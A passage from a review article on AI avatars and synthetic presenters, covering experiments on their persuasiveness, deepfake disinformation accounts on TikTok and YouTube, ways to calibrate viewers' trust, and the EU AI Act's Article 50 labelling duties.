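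AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. An avatar's face and voice might likewise affect actions without affecting opinions, or the reverse, so an experiment on avatars should measure both.

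### Four speaking avatars and a chatbot

The most direct comparison of avatars with text comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four avatars, type messages to a chatbot, or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale that described changes to its Arctic home, likenesses of the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Each conversation was about sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories (fruit, snacks, soap and shampoo).

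| Partner | Extra low-packaging choices, compared with no conversation | Credibility rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg avatar | 0.61 | 4.74 |
| Beluga whale avatar | 0.49 | 5.32 |
| Emma Watson avatar | 0.48 | 5.00 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | 0.40 | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | 4.69 |

The figures for choices are out of four and are adjusted for people's starting scores and personal characteristics. All four avatars beat both the chatbot and no conversation, and the differences between the avatars could easily be due to chance.

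The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman avatar and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary, anonymous character, similar instructions and the same facts. The woman produced about 40 more low-packaging choices per 100 people than the chatbot did. Yet people rated the two equally credible, so the avatar's advantage probably didn't come from seeming more expert or honest. The overtrust argument, by contrast, assumes that humanlike cues work by raising credibility. The voice experiments described earlier found higher trust but no extra persuasion.

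The whale, a stylised picture, was no less persuasive than the three human figures. But it spoke aloud in a human language and talked about its home and family as a person might, so the result is evidence against the importance of a human face, not of social cues in general.

The two famous faces resemble the celebrity case because the researchers told participants that the avatars were AI simulations neither woman had endorsed. Neither famous face changed participants' choices significantly more than the unnamed woman's did. If fame gives an avatar extra influence when viewers know the celebrity isn't involved, this experiment was too small to detect it.

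It is hard to tell which part of the avatar made the difference, because the avatar groups saw a picture, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies, while the chatbot group did none of these things. The picture didn't move, so the experiment provides little evidence about photorealistic talking faces. Speaking may have mattered more than seeing the picture, since people usually talk faster than they type and may have said more in the same five minutes. A group that spoke to a voice without a picture would have separated these explanations.

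The chatbot was also a weak comparison. Text conversations in other experiments changed opinions and behaviour substantially, but this one had no effect on choices. The researchers had told all five AI partners to keep their turns short and, apart from one comparison of refills with ordinary packaging, to give figures only when asked. This removed text's main advantage, the amount of information it can deliver. The result shows that a speaking avatar can be more persuasive than a terse chatbot, but a chatbot free to write 300 words packed with facts might do much better.

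Participants chose products by clicking on pictures, without buying anything, shortly after a conversation about packaging. Many could probably guess which picture the researchers hoped they would choose. Even people who had no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time. The avatars had no detectable effect on how much of a study bonus people were willing to donate to a climate cause, or on their willingness to share climate information. Only the whale made people's general environmental attitudes significantly greener than those of people who had no conversation.

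About two months later, 287 of the participants returned. Before any further conversation that day, people in the whale group chose 0.66 more low-packaging products than people in the group without conversations. No other group differed significantly from the no-conversation group. The whale group chose 0.33 more low-packaging products than the average of the other three avatar groups, but the margin of error just included zero, so the comparison doesn't establish that the whale was more memorable than the human figures. Some people had also taken part in an extra session in the meantime, so the follow-up doesn't show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

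One participant reported feeling empathy and guilt after talking to the whale, even though a language model had written its story. On Noggle's account, this is manipulative only if the designers thought the guilt was unwarranted. Nobody believes they are chatting with a real beluga, and some concern is appropriate if the Arctic is changing as the avatar described. The technique would be easier to condemn if a plastics company used a contented whale to reassure people.

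### Experiments in which a face or voice added little

Other studies found no clear gain from giving an AI a body. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive experiment in which giving an agent a body made people feel more strongly that it was present but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI version of themselves, decades older. It was a text chatbot, a voice, or a photorealistic avatar with the participant's aged face. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions strengthened participants' hope, motivation and sense of connection with their future selves. The avatar increased the vividness of the future self slightly more than the other formats did (1.08 points over the control group, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text),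 but the differences between the three formats were not significant.

With 92 people in four groups, *Future You* could reliably detect only very large differences between formats, of about 0.8 standard deviations. The unnamed woman's advantage over the chatbot in the shopping experiment was roughly half that size. A study as small as *Future You* would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it, so the two results don't contradict each other. The studies also measured different outcomes, since *Future You* measured how close people felt to their future selves and the shopping experiment measured which bar of soap they chose.

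Larger experiments on video suggest a small persuasive benefit at most. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one in which political messages were slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and another in which adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. In the simulated drone task described earlier, a face and voice also did little to increase the robot's influence.

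The best guess is that a face and voice add a modest amount of persuasion in some situations and none in others. They may help most when a message is short and the decision follows immediately, as in the shopping task. It is still uncertain how much of any gain comes from the face. In November 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) observed that researchers still needed to test what a visible body adds to a voice.

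### What is known about lookalikes

*Future You* is an extreme form of the lookalike case, except that participants knew whose face they were seeing. The resemblance also had a purpose, since someone deciding how much to save for retirement has good reason to think about the old person who will live on the money. Albrecht and colleagues describe research finding that bank customers who saw aged versions of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. That is a real financial decision, but on most accounts the bank was not manipulating its customers if it showed the picture openly and saving was in their interest.

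The insurer's hidden blend has no such justification, and there is some reason to think a similar technique would work. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, which Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite, a virtual agent was more persuasive when it copied people's gestures, and they didn't notice the copying. Both techniques exploit similarity without the viewer's knowledge, although copying someone's gestures is different from borrowing their features.

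A stronger resemblance could backfire. Albrecht and colleagues also cite a study in which people found avatars with their own faces much more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. An insurer that wanted to profit from resemblance would therefore do best to keep it slight, which would also make it hard for viewers to notice.

### Synthetic doctors and influencers

An AI copy can be less persuasive than the person it copies. Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 people in China a message about pancreatic cancer screening from either a real person or that person's digital avatar, who appeared as a doctor or as a blogger. Those who saw the avatar had weaker intentions to act on the message.

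Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a doctor can be held responsible for bad advice, while an avatar can't. Participants did see the avatar as less able to answer for what it said, and the gap was wider for the doctor than for the blogger. The explanation works only for viewers who realise that they are watching an avatar. Those who mistake it for the doctor will assume that someone with a medical licence is responsible for the advice.

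The weaker intentions aren't necessarily a bad outcome. Official US guidance advises against screening people for pancreatic cancer if they have no symptoms and no unusual risk, because the harms may outweigh the benefits.

Wang and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether people or AI presenters are more persuasive. In one, virtual influencers promoted products more successfully than human ones. In another, listeners found audiobooks more credible and persuasive when a person narrated them. Differences between audiences may explain part of the conflict. In *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (Boccacino, 2025), the communications researcher T. Makana Chock says that human influencers were more effective in a number of studies. But Chock's group found that people who strongly believe that machines are objective and accurate rated virtual influencers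 as more influential. Such people might trust an avatar more because they know it is artificial, which is the opposite of what sceptics of overtrust expect.

### Invented newsreaders and stolen faces

People already use avatars to spread false claims. In July 2026, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA published *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, an investigation of accounts fronted by AI-generated young women. CNA counted about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views in total.

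Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports that the investigation found at least 30 accounts that had posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026, more than 98% of them generated or altered by AI. The scripts mixed real events with invented ones. One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had pleaded with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass the country's port. The same faces, voices and scripts appeared on several accounts at similar times, which made one producer look like many independent commentators. TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had given it as examples, citing its rules against deceptive behaviour.

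Other makers copy real people who, unlike these women, already have a reputation. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes videos that use the likeness of the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba to mix praise for Singapore with falsehoods about it. The videos had more than a million views. *Revealed*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a case similar to that of the teacher's clone, in which social media accounts used deepfakes of real doctors and academics to promote health products. A deepfake of one of them, Professor Taylor-Robinson, gave advice about the menopause, on which he is not an expert. The makers had based some of the videos on his appearance before a parliamentary committee.

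The deepfaked professor is worse than the teacher's clone, because the university owned the course it slipped the advertisement into, and the praise for the software was true. But both exploit viewers' reasonable habit of believing an academic who seems to be speaking in that role.

Many people who make AI avatar videos seem to want money rather than political influence. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, examined TikTok accounts on which AI-generated doctors give health advice. Most didn't openly sell anything, but their large followings could qualify them for payments from TikTok's rewards program. The program requires at least 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and videos longer than a minute. Avatars make such videos cheap to produce, and the payment doesn't depend on whether the advice is sound.

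The same motive can produce false news. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found a network of TikTok accounts, with names such as Albion News, that combined real footage of politicians or newsreaders with AI-generated speech. The accounts made false claims about the British government and posted 197 videos in the first eight days of December 2025. Some of the network's videos drew more than 500,000 views. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted 43,798 AI-generated items in a month, or about four a day per account. Some of these items were plausible news about events that never happened.

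### Effects on viewers' beliefs

The figures from these investigations show that the videos reached people, but not that anyone believed them. Three million views across 550 videos is an average of about 5,500 each. A view can last a few seconds, and one person can account for many views. Some viewers probably believed the story about the foreign minister, while others scrolled past it or watched because it seemed absurd.

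Experts at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) told CNA that such campaigns may aim to make false claims familiar through repetition, so that people begin to doubt what the government tells them. This could work even if people don't believe any particular story. Someone who forgets the shipping story might still vaguely feel that Singapore is in trouble.

Research on familiarity gives this some support. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025) reports a study of 8,070 people in several countries. The researchers showed participants a fake video in which the American celebrity Kim Kardashian appears to admit manipulating people online for money. Those who had seen it before were more likely to believe the claim than those who hadn't. Repetition may be the reason, but the researchers didn't control who had already seen the video. People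 who dislike Kardashian may have been more likely both to come across it and to believe it.

Using many presenters could add to the effect of repetition. In Lee and Nass's experiment, several synthetic voices praising a book were more effective than one. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI try to persuade 480 people in Japan, by text chat, to improve their eating habits. For three of the four groups, a second AI joined the conversation as a fellow listener and doubted the advice at first. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI was eventually persuaded, most of all when it had chatted with them beforehand, and less when it stayed unconvinced. When 30 accounts repeat one script on a feed, viewers may be missing a dissenter who would make them harder to persuade.

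## Disclosure, warnings and other ways to improve calibration

A common proposal for dealing with misleading avatars is to label the presenter as artificial, but this doesn't directly indicate how accurate the presenter is. A filmed trainer who misremembers how to isolate a machine, for example, may be less accurate than an avatar reading a script that an engineer has checked.

Knowing that a lesson is AI-made could still help workers judge its accuracy if AI-made lessons contain more mistakes than filmed ones. Suppose 5% of instructions are wrong in filmed lessons and 10% in AI-made ones. A worker who learns that the conveyor video is AI-made should lower their confidence in each instruction from 95% to 90%. That improves calibration on average, but the worker now doubts all twelve instructions equally, which doesn't help them identify the wrong one about the stop button. If AI-made lessons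 are as accurate as filmed ones, the label only makes workers doubt correct instructions.

In signal detection theory, a label should change how readily viewers believe what they hear without much changing how well they tell true from false. It does remove one bad reason for trust, the belief that the instructor is a real colleague, filmed on camera, who has cleared a jam safely.

### The same advice from a doctor and from her avatar

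In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori tested how a labelled avatar affects trust and people's plans. They recruited 338 women online, aged 40 to 80, and advised each either to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. Some women heard the advice from a human doctor or psychotherapist, while the others heard the same words from a highly realistic avatar of that person, openly identified as an AI assistant. The women then rated the source and said how likely they were to book an appointment, look for more information and recommend the service to others.

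| Rating (out of 7) | AI avatar | Human | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.08 | 5.73 | −0.50 |
| Accuracy of the message | 5.25 | 5.64 | −0.29 |
| Eeriness scale | 4.38 | 5.25 | −0.62 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.82 | 4.72 | +0.06 |

The women trusted the avatar clearly less but were about as willing to follow its recommendations. Sartore and Signori also report that the women found the avatar eerier, although its mean on the eeriness scale is the lower of the two. The report and the mean are consistent only if a high score on their version of the scale means "not eerie", which they don't state.

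The intention result is fairly precise, with a rough 95% range for the avatar's effect from 0.3 points below the human to 0.5 points above, so a large loss of persuasion is unlikely. But the gap between avatar and human varied with the topic (p = 0.030), and the published test implies that it differed by about 0.7 points between mammography and psychotherapy. The avatar may therefore have raised intentions by nearly half a point for one topic and lowered them by about 0.3 for the other. Sartore and Signori don't report which topic had which effect.

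They suggest that a message about a woman's own health matters so much to her that she focuses more on what it says and less on who is speaking. They didn't measure how much the topic mattered to anyone or compare it with a trivial one. A simpler possibility is that many women had already decided whether to have a mammogram. The topic explained 17% of the variation in intentions, and the source explained 0.1%.

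In the Chinese experiment on cancer screening described in the previous section, a digital avatar did weaken people's intentions. Sartore and Signori think the results differed because their own avatar was clearly presented as artificial. They may be right, but the two experiments also differed in country, disease and audience.

The experiment has two gaps as a test of calibration. Nobody saw the avatar without its label, so the lower trust may come from the label or from something slightly artificial in the face. Also, none of the advice was deliberately false. If the label leaves women just as willing to follow good advice, it may well leave them just as willing to follow bad advice, and disclosure would then do little to protect viewers. Honest organisations, however, seem to lose little by disclosing.

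### A human label that learners did not believe

An organisation might be tempted to do the reverse and put a human name on AI-written words. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) studied this in an online tutorial that taught 148 adults, none of them advanced programmers, to draw pictures with code. Each learner submitted a program at four checkpoints and received comments that the same language model wrote from the same template. Two groups saw the comments labelled as AI-written, one after five seconds and the other after a minute. A third group also waited a minute but were told that a human teaching assistant had written the comments.

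Of the 50 people in the third group, 23 didn't believe in the teaching assistant. They did worse than learners who had waited just as long for comments with an honest AI label, writing programs that were 0.82 standard deviations shorter and 0.77 standard deviations less complex. About a quarter of them admitted to skimming the comments, compared with 7% to 10% of the other learners. The 27 who believed in the assistant or were unsure spent more time on the task than the AI-label group (948 seconds against 741), but the difference was not statistically significant after Morris and Maes applied their planned correction for testing several outcomes.

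The comparison between believers and disbelievers is the weak point because Morris and Maes assigned the labels at random but could not assign belief. They also asked about belief only after the tutorial. Participants who were already losing interest may have been quicker to suspect a machine, in which case their disbelief didn't cause their poor work. The two subgroups appeared similar beforehand in experience, age and attitudes to AI, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

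Comparing whole groups avoids the problem. If we weight the two subgroups by size, the believers' gain in time on task and the disbelievers' loss cancel almost exactly, and the programs are about a quarter of a standard deviation less complex than with the AI label. So the false human label brought no benefit on average, even before counting the effects of learners finding out that it was false. Morris and Maes recommend honest AI labels wherever a human one would not be credible.

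The comments in this experiment were text, with no face or voice. A photorealistic instructor's appearance implies a similar claim to be human, and viewers who realize the instructor is artificial may react in the same way. Because the experiment measured effort, it doesn't show whether either label made learners better at noticing a wrong comment.

### Teachers who object to their own clones

Some teachers worry that students would trust an AI clone of them too much. *Generative Lecture* (Jo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets students interrupt a recorded lecture with a question, which an AI clone of the lecturer answers. Of the five university lecturers who were shown it, three were uncomfortable with such a realistic double. One said, "I don't want students to 100% trust the AI answer with my face." Another feared that the clone "might say something I don't believe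 in". Yet four of the five agreed that a visible instructor made the exchange more engaging.

The first objection is about calibration, because the lecturer expects students to give the language model trust that only the lecturer has earned. The second is about authorship, and it would apply even if every answer were correct, because a lecturer can reasonably refuse to have opinions attributed to them that they never expressed.

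The lecturers proposed adding a visible AI tag, or replacing the realistic face with a cartoon or robot. Either change should let students know that the lecturer isn't speaking, but it wouldn't show them which answers are wrong. The lecturers' suggestions about which material needs checking are more useful for that. They were content to let the clone handle introductory programming, where they thought language models were reliable, but one wanted to check its answers on advanced material.

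Some of the 12 students who tried the system said that small mistakes felt more serious coming from a figure who looked like their instructor. If that reaction is common, a clone's visible errors would also damage trust in the real teacher. Jo and colleagues did not test the tag or the cartoon. Students learned about as much with the clone as with an ordinary video and a web search.

### What each remedy could change

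General caution leads viewers to reject some true claims along with the false ones. A remedy can avoid this by helping them tell the two apart, but only if it gives them information about particular claims.

| Remedy | What it could change | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Label giving AI origin | Readiness to believe | With a realistic avatar, but without false advice |
| Stylised face | Readiness to believe | With avatars, but without false claims |
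| Cited sources | Ability to tell true from false, if viewers check them | Text only |
| Visible inconsistencies | Ability to tell true from false, if errors cause contradictions | Text only |
| Stated model limits | Either, depending on how specific they are | Medical images and scores, without a presenter |
| Warnings during a conversation | Either, depending on when they appear | Related methods, mainly in text |
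| Prompt correction of errors | The accuracy of the source, and what viewers know about it | Feedback in text chat |

### Sources and explanations

The best evidence concerns cited sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Kim and colleagues prepared Theta's answers in advance so they could control whether each was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. The last two columns below show discrimination and bias, calculated from the published averages using the formulas given earlier.

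| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without sources, d′ was negative because people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded better.

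Sources raised d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.5 and hardly changed their general readiness to believe, as a good remedy should. Explanations mainly made people readier to believe an answer, whether it was right or wrong. A talking instructor spends most of a lesson explaining, and does so fluently, so a video may well make viewers readier to believe it without helping them judge whether it is right.

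Even when answers came with sources, people accepted 68% of the wrong ones, and 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they ignored the links, and about 20% if there were none. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

The links in the experiment were also real and mostly relevant. Some participants said that the presence of links made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had none. Invented references could therefore make an AI system's answers seem more credible too. References are even harder to check in a video, because the viewer has to pause, leave the lesson and find the right page. The safety manager could show the page number of the conveyor's manual next to each step, but a worker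 dealing with a jammed belt may not look it up.

### Inconsistencies and multiple answers

Three of the twelve explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One concerned whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave implied about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But the contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, and those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues propose that software should highlight contradictions for readers. Listeners would need that help more, since the two halves of a spoken contradiction may come a minute apart.

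Another way to expose inconsistency is to ask a model the same question several times. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people ten answers at once, hoping that the variety would make the model seem less like a single knowledgeable person. The variety had no significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed, though a study this small could reliably detect only a large effect.

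Several participants took agreement among the answers as a sign that they were right, which is risky. One test question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In the set of answers that Swoopes and colleagues print as an illustration, eight of the ten begin by naming a woman who is the oldest in her family, so someone who trusted the majority would have been confident in a wrong answer. The wrong line in the conveyor lesson contradicts nothing else in the script, and every copy of the video repeats it, so neither method would catch it.

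### Stated limits

A company could also begin a lesson by telling viewers what the system does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 418 people in the UK and a program that judges whether photographs of skin lesions show melanoma. Five groups received different introductions. Some saw examples of confident or unsure predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the program's verdict. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

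Only the introduction that described these limits made a reliable difference, and only on some measures. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how far people's case-by-case trust was from the program's real performance, while the set of cases they saw explained about 31%.

Ventura and colleagues infer that experience matters more than prior information, but their comparison overstates the effect of experience. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 without thinking, people whose cases the program got right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases it got right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points, even though neither group had noticed how accurate the program was. Some of the 31% probably arises this way, because the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

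The researchers also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants were never told which verdicts were correct, so they had little to learn from. A warning might help more if it described a limit specific enough to act on. "This system sometimes makes mistakes" applies equally to all twelve conveyor instructions, but a worker told that "nobody has checked the electrical steps" would know which ones to doubt.

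### Warnings, stylised faces and corrections

The timing of a warning during a conversation matters for the same reason. A reminder every five minutes that the presenter is an AI can only make viewers more cautious overall. A warning just before a doubtful sentence could improve discrimination, as the rising tones did in the submarine experiment described earlier. Kim and colleagues describe studies that marked uncertain passages in AI-written text or added phrases expressing doubt. Only some types helped people rely on the right answers. How well the software estimates its own errors limits how useful such a warning can be.

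A designer can also interrupt viewers instead of warning them. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people who had to commit to their own answer before seeing AI advice were less likely to rely on it too much. The designer could stop the conveyor video and ask workers how they would make the machine safe. An electrician would then notice that the next instruction conflicts with their answer, though a new worker might only guess. A delay alone may help with some tasks. In the coding tutorial, learners who waited a minute for comments labelled as AI wrote programs 0.55 standard deviations more complex than those who waited five seconds. Morris and Maes suggest that the delay gave learners time to reflect. No one has tested whether a pause helps people catch a presenter's errors.

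The evidence for using stylised faces is weaker. Cartoons were slightly less credible than realistic avatars in the German experiment and about as trustworthy in the experiment with virtual doctors. Neither experiment included false claims. At best, a cartoon instructor would make workers somewhat more sceptical of everything in the lesson, including the correct instructions for locking off the power.

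Promptly correcting an error changes the lesson itself as well as how viewers judge it. Once the safety manager replaces the incorrect line about the stop button, later viewers would be right to trust the lesson fully. Workers who saw the old version still need a message that names the mistake, because a silently corrected video won't reach them. With a live presenter, the company would have to search its records for everyone who received the same wrong answer.

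The closest evidence comes from the chat experiments, where showing people the right answers more than halved the share who later followed a consistently wrong adviser. The experimenters gave that feedback in text. An avatar that corrects itself might have a weaker effect, or might even lead viewers to trust it more than its accuracy justifies because it seems honest.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

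The main legal duties on synthetic presenters in Europe are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). According to the law firm Cobalt, an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left that date in place. However, makers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add hidden markings to their output (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

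Three of the EU AI Act's transparency duties are relevant here. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the Act.

- The maker of a system that talks with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the conversation starts. This covers live avatars. The maker can omit the notice only if the artificial nature is obvious, which the Commission limits to cases with "almost no doubt left".
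- The maker of a system that generates video, audio, images or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Viewers normally can't see this mark.
- An organisation that uses AI to produce a "deep fake" must tell viewers, in a way they can see or hear without special tools, that the content is artificial.

In the Commission's reading, the third duty covers realistic avatars of people who could plausibly exist, as well as copies of real people. It applies if viewers might take the video for authentic, even if nobody intends to deceive them. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The photorealistic conveyor instructor would therefore very likely need a label, even though only staff see the video. A cartoon instructor probably wouldn't need one, and neither would a realistic video that the company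 generated before 2 August 2026, since the duty doesn't apply to older deep fakes.

One notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders when people are more easily misled, as with health or financial advice, or when the users are children. It also warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

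A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply, but organisations can also meet their duties by other means (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories promise to put an icon or label where people notice it at once, and normally to build it into the content itself. A spoken notice can supplement the visible one.

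### Broadcasters, schools and cloned teachers

Article 50 requires a broadcaster to label a synthetic newsreader it makes itself. The duty doesn't cover someone else's AI-generated video that the broadcaster only transmits, though the European Commission encourages it to preserve existing marks. The lighter rules for films and satire wouldn't apply to the newsreader, because the Commission excludes purely informative content, such as news reporting, from them.

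The rules for written news are different. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts, not just the spelling. Munch notes that media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify. The Act contains no such exemption for deep fakes, so a station that has reviewed a bulletin and takes editorial responsibility for it can publish the text without a label but must label an avatar that reads it aloud.

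*Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* notes that the Act doesn't explicitly address deepfakes in education, so schools and universities come under Article 50's general duties. The Commission lists education among the settings where talking AI systems need a notice, and notices for children must be easy for them to understand. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education also recommends transparency about content, but it isn't legally binding.

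The Commission states that a label doesn't make an otherwise unlawful copy lawful, so a university that clones a lecturer still needs a legal basis for using their personal data and must respect any national rights over their image and voice. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* recommends legal procedures for informed consent and full disclosure whenever a course uses a real educator's face or voice. Consent to being copied would not resolve the lecturers' complaint about answers they never approved. A university could address this by letting lecturers decide which topics the clone may discuss and review a sample of its answers.

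### Whether these duties improve calibration

Disclosure duties should reduce the overtrust that comes from mistaking an avatar for a person, and this benefit will grow as avatars become harder to tell from real people.

Disclosure labels do little about errors from a presenter that viewers already know is artificial. In the chat experiments, people readily followed wrong advice from an adviser they knew was an AI. The Commission's reminders for health and financial advice just repeat that the presenter is artificial. The required label is also the same whether a specialist has verified the script or nobody has read it, so viewers can't use it to decide which video to trust more.

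Viewers who get used to seeing an AI icon may assume that a video without one is genuine, when it could be an older deepfake or come from a maker who ignores the law. The people behind the invented newsreaders and the stolen likenesses of doctors described in the previous section have little reason to comply.

The exemption for reviewed text comes closer to calibrating trust, because it depends on someone having checked the facts. Lawmakers could build on it by letting organisations state on an avatar's label who checked the script and when. A label such as "AI presenter; script checked by the site electrician in October 2026" would give a warehouse worker more reason to trust a lesson about the conveyor than the icon alone. It would also identify someone responsible for any mistake. The label would be only as reliable as the checking behind it, and viewers might believe it too readily, so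 researchers should test it on lessons that contain errors before anyone requires it.
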